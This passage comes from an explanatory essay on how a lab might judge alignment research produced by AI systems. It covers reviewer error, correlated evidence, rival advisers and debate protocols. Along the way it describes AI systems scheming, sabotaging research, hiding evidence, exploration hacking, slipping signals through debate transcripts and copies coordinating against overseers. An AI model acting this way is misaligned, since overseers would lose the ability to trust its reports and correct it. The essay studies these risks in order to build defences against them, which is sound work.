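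Christiano also thought that fooling a reviewer who has ten minutes is easier than doing good work, but that this quickly reverses in a long review with well-informed critics. Another participant was less hopeful, arguing that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning to recognize a good cipher. Reviewers may still be at an early stage of learning to recognize good alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) illustrates this worry with a debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. Many people who followed it in 2021 could not tell who was right, and they might be just as unsure about the arguments of an AI doing alignment research.

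Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert cannot get the client to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks the video is too optimistic, because a client this ignorant would probably not have hired a real expert. The client also would not notice that the work had failed, so trying again would not help.

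A review published with the essay replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even an imperfect client gets some benefit from an expert. The review argues that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and open debate would rarely favor better ideas. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about how people learn.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of the disagreement with Christiano to this one question. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object would reveal avoidable flaws that the buyer never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. One reader objected that research into popular products more often reveals clever features that buyers hadn't appreciated.

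Both can be right, since a refrigerator with hidden faults may still be worth buying. Delegation can likewise be worthwhile on average even if nobody notices some faults in the work. But when a powerful AI system is released, one hidden fault could do more harm than many good decisions could make up for. Wentworth still thinks delegating most alignment work has a significant chance of succeeding, but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

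### When training hides the errors

Bowkis and colleagues develop the doubtful view in more detail. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. If an AI researcher learned from reviewers who shared a mistake like this, it would learn to repeat it. Fuzziness alone does not worry them, because people can agree that a picture shows a bus without being able to define a bus.

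Training for approval can also make the reviewers' approval less informative. Suppose an AI researcher writes 100 arguments, of which 50 are sound, 40 have flaws that reviewers notice, and 10 have flaws that they miss. The reviewers accept 60 arguments, and 83 percent of those are sound. The developers then train the AI researcher until the reviewers accept everything it writes. If training replaces 20 of the 40 noticeably flawed arguments with sound ones and the other 20 with arguments whose flaws reviewers miss, the AI researcher now writes 70 sound arguments instead of 50, but the share of accepted arguments that are sound falls from 83 to 70 percent. Acceptance becomes more reliable only if training replaces more than five in six of the noticeably flawed arguments with sound ones.

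The reviewers would see fewer mistakes and might reasonably conclude they could check less carefully. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems will produce more research than people do, which pressures reviewers to work quickly.

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find. One reason is that AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI researcher might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Another reason is that a solution for very capable systems might rely on ideas that no human reviewer can follow.

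Work that seems clear-cut also requires judgment. An AI system that searches for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, what situations to create and how to describe ambiguous results. If it also designs the measure of success, a flaw in that measure will affect all later research that uses it. A laboratory therefore can't protect itself just by having AI systems run the experiments and people interpret the results.

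### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming but all assume the same theory of what drives AI behavior. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose the laboratory initially gives the system a 50 percent chance of being safe. A paper has an 80 percent chance of a favorable result if the system is safe and a 40 percent chance if it is not, so each favorable paper doubles the odds that the system is safe. Ten independent favorable papers would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance that the system is safe to 99.9 percent.

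Now suppose all ten papers assume that the system cannot recognize a test. The laboratory thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is false, in which case an unsafe system does as well on every test as a safe one. After n favorable papers, the odds that the system is unsafe are

0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1 to 1.

More papers shrink the first term but have no effect on the second.

| Favorable papers | Chance the system is safe, if the papers are independent | Chance the system is safe, if they share the assumption |
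|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 90.9% |

With ten papers, the chance that the system is unsafe is 9.2 percent, more than 90 times what the laboratory would calculate if it treated the papers as independent. If the laboratory considers releasing an unsafe system 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, it should require 99 percent confidence that the system is safe before releasing it. Treating the papers as independent would therefore lead it to release a system it should hold back, even though every paper reported its results accurately.

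Ten favorable results should also make the laboratory less sure of its assumption that the system can't recognize tests. The probability that the assumption is true falls from 90 to 82 percent, because a system that can recognize tests is more likely to pass all ten.

An eleventh paper that relied on the same assumption would raise the chance that the system is safe by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one that did not would raise it to 95.2 percent. The laboratory could do better still by planning from the start for papers that rely on different assumptions. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, each with a 10 percent chance of being false, ten favorable results would put the chance that the system is safe at 98.4 percent. With three unrelated assumptions, it would be 99.3 percent, enough to justify release.

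This calculation is easy because the laboratory knows what the papers have in common, which it may not know in practice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers written by copies of one AI system can share errors that come from its training, and that human reviewers share biases too. Comparing papers in pairs would not find every connection. For example, if one person flips two fair coins and another reports whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but knowing two is enough to work out the third.

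A shared assumption can also make many papers unreliable at once. For example, they might all assume that a system cannot influence its own training to preserve its goals. That assumption would fail if a more capable system learned to do so.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A map makes known connections harder to ignore, but it can't include connections that nobody has noticed. The laboratory could instead ask an AI researcher to select the few most important papers. This would simplify the calculation, but the laboratory would have to trust the AI researcher's judgment of what is important.

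### Why skepticism stalls

An argument proves that a system is safe only if the AI researcher could not have produced an equally convincing one for an unsafe system. Suppose reviewers cannot tell sound arguments from the best flawed ones. In effect, the AI researcher then sends the same message m whether the system is safe or unsafe, so

T(m) = {safe, unsafe}.

A laboratory that assumes the worst will treat the system as unsafe and reject the argument, even if the argument is sound. Unraveling cannot start, because the AI researcher with a safe system has no message that one with an unsafe system could not also send. In the apple example, it starts because a seller with seven apples can print a label that a seller with six cannot.

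The laboratory could be less strict and accept arguments that usually turn out to be right. To do that, it would need to know how often the AI researcher produces flawed arguments that pass review. Reviewers can't learn this from their own decisions if they miss the flaws.

It helps for a laboratory to reject every argument it doesn't understand, because an AI researcher with a simpler sound argument will then have a reason to use it. Similarly, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop, but a programmer can easily write one that obviously does, so a customer can send back any program too complicated to judge. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that a good code reviewer asks for an explanation of anything confusing, so the greater danger is code that seems clear but that the reviewer has misunderstood. Asking for simpler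 arguments doesn't remove this danger, and some true conclusions may have no simple argument.

The laboratory could assume the worst about missing experimental results because it had a list of the tests, but no such list exists for the objections to an argument. An honest AI researcher can report every objection it thought of and still miss the decisive one, and a reader cannot tell from the report whether anything is missing.

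A laboratory that assumes the worst will at least make a cautious decision about releasing a system, but other conceptual questions may not have a cautious answer. Suppose an AI researcher argues that the laboratory should move staff from studying flattery to studying scheming. The laboratory will leave scheming understudied if it rejects the argument and flattery understudied if it accepts. Either could be the worse mistake, so the laboratory has to judge how strong the argument is.

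### Checking part of an argument

A counterexample can prove that a conceptual argument is flawed, though nobody can prove that one is sound. Christiano made this point about ciphers in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, where he said that recognizing a successful attack is easier than inventing one. An AI researcher that is promoting its own argument has no reason to volunteer a counterexample, but the laboratory can search for one or pay someone else to.

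When a search finds no flaw in an argument, the result is useful only if the laboratory knows how often such a search finds flaws that exist. In the earlier example, reviewers accepted 100 arguments, of which 70 were sound. If a second search finds the flaws in 24 of the 30 bad ones, 70 of the remaining 76 arguments (92 percent) are sound. If it finds flaws in only 3, the share is 72 percent, barely above the original 70 percent.

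To measure this, Carlsmith suggests putting deliberate mistakes into conceptual work and testing whether people who miss them on their own can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Having an AI system plant the errors should make the exercise more realistic than having people do it. If a team found all of 30 planted flaws, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than one in ten flaws of that kind. The result would be weaker evidence about flaws that survived training because nobody noticed them.

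Some arguments also imply predictions. Suppose the AI researcher says its method works because it stops the model from trying to please the user. The method should then also reduce flattery, which the AI researcher did not train against. The laboratory gives the explanation a 50 percent chance of being right, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that flattery would fall if it is. Seeing flattery fall would raise the chance that the explanation is right to 75 percent if flattery had a 30 percent chance of falling under other explanations, but only to 53 percent if it had an 80 percent chance.

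The laboratory should look for predictions on which competing explanations disagree, and register them before running the test. Even a correct explanation of the method's results does not establish whether the model would behave differently with more power, and the most important prediction is often one that nobody can test safely.

Another approach is to break the argument into steps that are easier to judge. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, because a large team of untrained people probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps if each step is easier to judge than the whole. But some steps are still fuzzy, such as deciding how much we can learn about real misalignment from an experiment on an artificially misaligned model, and experts may disagree about them.

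The laboratory also has to combine its judgments of the steps into a verdict on the whole argument. Suppose an argument is right only if all ten of its steps are right, and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each. If errors in the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. It rises to 95 percent if the errors would all occur together, and falls to 50 percent if no two could occur together. The same judgments of the steps are therefore compatible with any probability from 50 to 95 percent. Shared errors make this argument more reliable because a single wrong step is enough to make it fail. They had the opposite effect on the ten papers, since each paper was supposed to provide a separate reason to believe the conclusion.

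A failure may not show which step was wrong. The discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. When it fails, a worker who built one part may not know whether that part was to blame, and finding out could be a large project.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI system periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The developers would score these studies by how well another AI system could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. If the originals shared a false assumption, a good condensation would probably reproduce it, since it is scored on predicting their conclusions. But people would have far fewer studies to read, so they would have a better chance of noticing the shared assumption.

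### Judging the process behind an argument

Reviewers can also consider where an argument came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it and experts reviewed it.

Most judgments rest on both the content of a claim and what is known about its source. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably could not invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, an equally good alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, when an AI does alignment research, its arguments become weaker evidence as it becomes more capable of arguing persuasively for false conclusions.

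In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wentworth noted that people who write their own proposals know something about the thinking behind them, so they can trust the process as well as the result. They can also show this thinking to others, and a whole train of thought is harder to fake than a conclusion. Wentworth expects this to work less well for AI systems, whose thinking may be very different from ours. It might be easier for an AI system to write a plausible human-style explanation than to reason that way.

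Carlsmith is more hopeful, because researchers can study AI systems far more thoroughly than they can study people. They can observe a system in a huge range of situations, examine its internal workings, and test whether good performance carries over to harder tasks. If people can evaluate problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a system trained on levels 1 and 2 would also do well at level 3.

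Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this can settle the matter. A laboratory might train an AI researcher to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would also learn to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, good predictions would show only that it understands flawed tests. The laboratory cannot measure how well the skill carries over unless it can already judge performance on the task it cares about. The step from level 2 to level 3 may also differ in kind from the step from level 1 to level 2, particularly if the harder work has no clear criteria for success.

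Carlsmith acknowledges that scheming can also make process evidence unreliable. The laboratory would need to rule out scheming before relying on how the system behaves under study, but ruling it out is one of the problems the laboratory wanted the AI researcher to help solve.

A set of arguments may all depend on trusting the process that produced them. Suppose a laboratory starts at 50 percent confidence that a system is safe and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its AI researcher would argue convincingly for safety whether or not the system is safe. No number of arguments from the AI researcher can then raise the laboratory's confidence above 95.2 percent. To go higher, the laboratory needs better evidence about the AI researcher, or evidence from a source that does not share its faults.

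The two sides mostly agree on which experiments would help. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent string theory results from an AI system's training data, then testing whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. For forecasting, researchers could train a system only on information up to a certain date and ask it about later events. Bowkis and colleagues likewise propose using tasks that only experts can judge, and completed research projects too recent for the AI system to have seen. Leike's weak claim would gain support if non-experts with AI help usually reached the right answer, while the doubters' view would gain support if they became more confident without becoming more accurate. These experiments need questions with known answers, so they are easiest to run where the conceptual problem is least severe. Carlsmith suggests partly addressing this limitation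 by using specific philosophical questions on which experts agree.

Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies want AI systems to do other work that is hard to judge, such as planning a business strategy or looking for cancer treatments. They will therefore spend money on better evaluation whether or not they care about alignment. A company can usually recover from a bad business plan, but Carlsmith warns that a mistake in a safety case might not allow a second attempt.

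Researchers also disagree about how many chances a laboratory will get to correct its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that other sciences correct their mistakes through repeated testing, while alignment researchers may discover theirs only after releasing a dangerous system. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Leike replies that developers release a series of gradually improving models and can improve their safeguards as they go. In another recent post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes earlier models that lied or cheated on coding tests, but he is optimistic that the problem can be solved. People could see those faults. Gradual releases give developers less protection against a fault that appears only when a system has enough power to benefit from it, because the safeguards would seem to work in every earlier release.

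Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment first, especially the parts that will matter for systems more capable than today's. Even some understanding usually helps a client get better work. This gives laboratories a reason to keep some human researchers working on conceptual problems, even if an AI researcher is faster, so that those researchers can still recognize a bad argument.

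## Whether opposing AI advisers can replace direct checking

A laboratory that cannot fully judge an AI researcher's report could ask a second AI system to attack it. If the report leaves out a failed test, a rival whose goal is to get the method rejected has a reason to mention it. Courts hear from both sides for the same reason. If this approach worked well enough, the laboratory would not have to list every test itself or be suspicious whenever the report didn't mention one.

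### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts, who described the skeptical strategy for dealing with a single sender, also asked when competition could make it unnecessary. An unsophisticated receiver, who takes evidence at face value and infers nothing from silence, still reaches the fully informed decision if, in every state, some informed party would gain from correcting a mistaken decision and can prove the correction. That party would speak up whenever the receiver was about to make a mistake.

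In the earlier example, a training method's quality is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Suppose the laboratory now has two AI advisers, a promoter who wants it to rely on the method as much as possible and a critic who wants it to do so as little as possible. Both know the quality and can prove it. If neither shows anything, the laboratory naively keeps its estimate at 1.5.

| True quality | Estimate with the promoter alone | Estimate with both advisers |
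|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The critic can also make up for a missing list of tests. Suppose a useless method passed one of 20 tests. The promoter shows the pass, and the critic shows the 19 failures because each one lowers the laboratory's estimate. The laboratory sees all 20 results even if it never thought to ask how many tests there were.

Competition can even help against a saboteur who hides which of two safety methods works, a case where skepticism failed. If each method has its own promoter, the promoter whose method works will prove that it does.

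### When the rival does not help

This depends on the critic's interests. If the second adviser also gains when the laboratory relies on the method, neither adviser will reveal a quality of 0 or 1, and adding more advisers with the same interest would not change that.

The critic also needs access to the evidence. Suppose quality can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and half the time the promoter has a finding that proves what it is. If the promoter is the only adviser and the laboratory interprets silence correctly, the promoter hides findings that quality is below 0.41, and the laboratory learns the quality 29 percent of the time. If there is also a critic who always has the same finding as the promoter, one of them will show it, and the laboratory learns the quality 50 percent of the time. When both are silent, the laboratory knows that neither has a finding, so it no longer suspects an honest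 promoter who has nothing to show.

Now suppose each adviser has an independent 50 percent chance of holding the finding. At least one of them has it 75 percent of the time, but the laboratory sees it only 50 percent of the time. The difference is the 25 percent of cases in which only the adviser it would hurt has the finding and does not disclose it. The laboratory should therefore give the critic the promoter's complete logs instead of relying on the critic to gather evidence separately.

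A less obvious problem is that when disclosure is costly, each adviser discloses less if the other discloses more, even if they want opposite things. Kartik and colleagues find this in a model where advisers hold separate evidence about the same question. If disclosure costs nothing in that model, each adviser discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

Suppose the promoter can raise the laboratory's estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 by disclosing a finding, but loses 0.15 by disclosing it. Without a critic, it discloses because the gain of 0.2 exceeds the loss. With a critic, the promoter expects the critic's evidence, on average, to correct part of the laboratory's mistake, because it knows the method is better than the laboratory would otherwise think. If it expects that evidence to raise the estimate to 0.4, disclosure would add only 0.1, which is less than the loss, so it stays silent.

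The laboratory gains the critic's evidence but loses some of the promoter's, and Kartik and colleagues show that the laboratory can end up worse off. But when advisers lose something by hiding evidence, for example through penalties, each discloses more when the other does, and a second adviser always helps. A laboratory with rival advisers therefore has a further reason to pay for the checks itself and penalize proven concealment.

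Milgrom and Roberts found that in some settings a receiver needs both competition and sophisticated skepticism. An experiment with human subjects suggests that receivers do not learn skepticism from competition. In Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019), senders drew a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and receivers guessed any number they were not shown. In one version, two senders with separate numbers competed to be the one the receiver preferred, because the preferred sender was more likely to be paid.

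Competition between senders raised the share of 2s they revealed from 25 to 41 percent, and the share of 3s from 71 to 85 percent. Receivers earned more as a result, but their guesses about hidden numbers did not improve significantly. Both senders wanted high guesses, so the experiment is closer to two AI researchers promoting different methods than to a promoter and a critic.

### How little the critic has to prove

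So far the advisers could prove the exact quality, which is rarely possible in alignment research. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) look for rules that lead a receiver to the truth even if the receiver knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They show that when the receiver knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, surprisingly little proof is needed, because some speaker will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

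A simplified version in which the laboratory knows what each adviser wants shows how this can work. The promoter states the method's quality without proving anything. The laboratory believes this statement unless the critic proves the stated quality is too high, in which case it treats the method as worthless. The promoter does best by telling the truth, because overstating the quality would reduce the laboratory's estimate to 0 and understating it would also lower the estimate. Nobody has to prove that the method works, which is encouraging for conceptual arguments because they are easier to refute than to prove.

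However, the critic has to find the counterexample. Suppose it succeeds with probability r. A promoter who falsely claims a quality of 3 can expect an average estimate of 3(1 − r), so a promoter whose method has quality 2 will be honest if r is at least 1/3, and one whose method has quality 1 will be honest if r is at least 2/3. A promoter with a worthless method would get an estimate of 0 by being honest, so it will claim 3 unless r is 1.

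The laboratory can deter this with a penalty F for refuted claims, provided that

3(1 − r) ≤ rF.

A penalty of 1 is enough if the critic finds 75 percent of overstatements, but the penalty has to be 27 if the critic finds only 10 percent. That is nine times what the promoter gains from the best possible estimate. Rivalry between advisers therefore works best on claims whose flaws are easy to find.

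### How a debate narrows a claim

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about a question, a human judges the debate, and the developers reward the winner. The three researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

The judge does not have to check everything. Suppose one debater claims that a model answered 900 of 1,024 test questions honestly, when the true number is 850. The other debater disputes the total, so the first has to give a count for each half of the test, say 460 and 440. At least one of these counts must be too high, and the second debater picks one that is. The first debater then divides that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds one question remains, and the judge reads the model's answer to it.

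If the first debater had instead given the judge a full list with 50 false entries, a judge who checked one answer at random would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding a false one. The debate leads the judge directly to a false entry, provided the second debater knows the true totals.

Debaters can divide an argument into smaller claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares a debate between strong opponents to a game of Go, which follows only one of many possible sequences of moves but still gives evidence of who is the better player. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could help a judge settle questions whose full answers would be far too long to read. Real debaters have limits, which can leave them unable to refute a false argument.

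### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this difficulty the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, although both may know it is there.

Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step to attack, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. It could tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The honest debater therefore cannot prove its case, and the debater with the more confusing argument has the advantage.

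Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published in 2025, changes the second debater's task. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The estimator can express doubt about the argument without knowing where the mistake is. For example, if each of 1,000 steps is 99.9 percent likely to be right and errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being right.

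According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the main result is that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as a dishonest opponent, under an assumption called stability. Stability means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. The 1,000-step argument is not stable, because raising the probability that each step is right from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the chance that the whole argument is right from 37 to 90 percent.

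Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol gives no answer when a question is unstable, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Safety arguments may often be unstable, because many fail if any one of a long series of steps is wrong.

### What a safety case based on debate still lacks

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it this way while it works. Four claims then have to hold:

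- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers most of the time.
- The agent does not become much less accurate once it is in use.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues consider the argument weak with current techniques. For the first claim, one major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The researchers suggest several tests for this but do not know of a reliable one.

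The second claim depends on human judges. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if people consistently misjudge some kind of argument, the debaters will learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Some truths may also be impossible to defend step by step, because an expert knows them only from seeing many cases. And prover-estimator debate does not stop a prover from using one word in different senses in different steps, which a judge who sees only one of those steps will not notice.

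The last claim restricts the argument to work in which a few errors do little damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1 percent are bad. That is 10 bad actions on average, which is reassuring if sabotage would take 50 but not if it would take 5. A single error in deciding whether to release a powerful system can do serious damage.

Buhl and colleagues reported that experiments with people and language models had mostly found that debate makes judges more accurate, though not always when there were few rounds or the debaters knew little more than the judge. But most of these experiments used the same set of reading questions and did not break arguments down very far, so they are weak evidence about debates over long research papers.

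### When the advisers' biases cancel out

Debate rewards advisers for winning. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead study several AI systems that each try to influence a user's decision. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system aims to help patients recover but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies have a system, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out, and the systems' average goal matches the doctor's.

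Let u be the user's payoff and Uᵢ the payoff of AI system i, both of which depend on the user's action and the state of the world. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted average of the systems' payoffs is within ε of the user's, apart from the constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. No single system has to be close to what the user wants.

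Let V be the payoff the user could expect with one perfectly aligned AI. If such an AI could always lead the user to the best action, the user gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium.

The proof relies on what would happen if one of the systems switched to behaving like a perfectly aligned AI. The user would learn the best action and take it, whichever system had switched. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise. This average is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the user's payoff could rise by at most 2ε. The user's payoff must therefore already be within 2ε of V.

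For the laboratory, the condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose the laboratory wants its reliance a to match the quality t, so its payoff is −(a − t)². If the promoter's payoff is −(a − t)² + a and the critic's is −(a − t)² − a, their average is the laboratory's payoff. But if the promoter cares only about increasing reliance and the critic only about reducing it, no average of their payoffs depends on accuracy, so the theorem does not apply. Milgrom and Roberts's result can still apply to them, because it requires only that someone gain from correcting each mistake.

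A bias that all the advisers share is a bigger problem. If every adviser's payoff is −(a − t)² + a, any average of their payoffs is the same function, so adding more advisers with that payoff will not help.

Collina and colleagues also assume that each system commits to rules for conducting conversations, and that the user knows all of these rules and responds perfectly. Fixing a model's weights is a kind of commitment, but nobody can predict everything a language model will say. Other versions of the theorem relax some of these assumptions. In one, the user tests each system and then interacts only with the best one.

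One test of the condition used 100 rewordings of one prompt to create AI "personas" that judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The target was another language model's judgments, so the test might not reveal a bias that language models share. The best weighted average of the personas' judgments was much closer to the target than any single persona's. The same pattern appeared with film ratings, where the target came from people.

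### Winning honestly with another aim

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where many true arguments would prove that it is. A debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose the arguments that suggest that cause.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a method against deception works, when it does not. The winner could prove that it fails by citing only cases that involved training examples written by people. The laboratory would correctly reject the method, but might also conclude that AI systems should write the examples in future. The losing debater has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on the verdict.

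Holland and colleagues analyze this mathematically in a form of debate with many rounds. In each round, one debater reports a probability and the other can challenge it. The first debater can shift each report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. If the shift Δ is small enough, it barely affects the chance of winning. Over T rounds, the information that the transcript carries about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

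Δ²T

until it levels off. Halving the shift therefore means taking about four times as many rounds to convey the same information, but a long enough debate can still convey a lot.

One partial remedy is to let the second debater challenge the average error over a series of rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a consistent shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. The judge has to do more work, and the check is designed for shifts that keep going in the same direction, so it would not catch a debater who only chose which true arguments to use. The analysis also measures what a transcript reveals, not whether people would change their minds because of it. But the bridge example does not depend on this mathematics, and a laboratory that uses debate transcripts to plan its research should expect the same problem.

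### Whether copies of one system are real opponents

The simplest way to get two AI advisers is to run the same model twice and reward one copy for defending a report and the other for attacking it. The copies then have opposite rewards in the debate, but they may still share other aims. If training has left the model with another aim, such as getting more computing power for AI research, neither copy gains by correcting a mistake that serves it. Likewise, two copies of the saboteur would both stay silent about which safety method works.

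Copies may be able to cooperate without communicating. Buhl and colleagues plan to reset their agent between runs so that bad actions cannot build up, but they warn that separate runs might still coordinate because they share an underlying system. Each could work out what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. If ten runs in the earlier example coordinated, they would have about 100 bad actions to work with instead of 10. This possibility is only theoretical, but a laboratory cannot rule it out just by keeping the copies apart.

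A critic with the promoter's logs can correct whatever the promoter leaves out, but will overlook the same mistakes if the two share blind spots. Buhl and colleagues would use an important research paper only if it passed several debates in a row. If each debate lets through 10 percent of bad papers, three independent debates let through only one in 1,000, but three with the same blind spot still let through 10 percent.

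Using a critic from another developer should reduce both problems, although models trained on similar text and human judgments may still share some mistakes and biases. Giving an outside critic access to confidential logs also creates a security risk, so a laboratory may prefer to train a separate critic itself, with different data and different rewards.

The exercise suggested earlier for human reviewers, which uses reports that omit unfavorable results, can also test a critic. The share of omissions the critic finds is an estimate of r for omissions of that kind. If a copy of the AI researcher finds 30 percent of them and an outside model finds 70 percent, the outside model is the better critic even if it is less capable overall. A critic that recognized the exercise might report the planted omissions and ignore real ones, so the laboratory itself should also compare some ordinary reports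 with the full logs.
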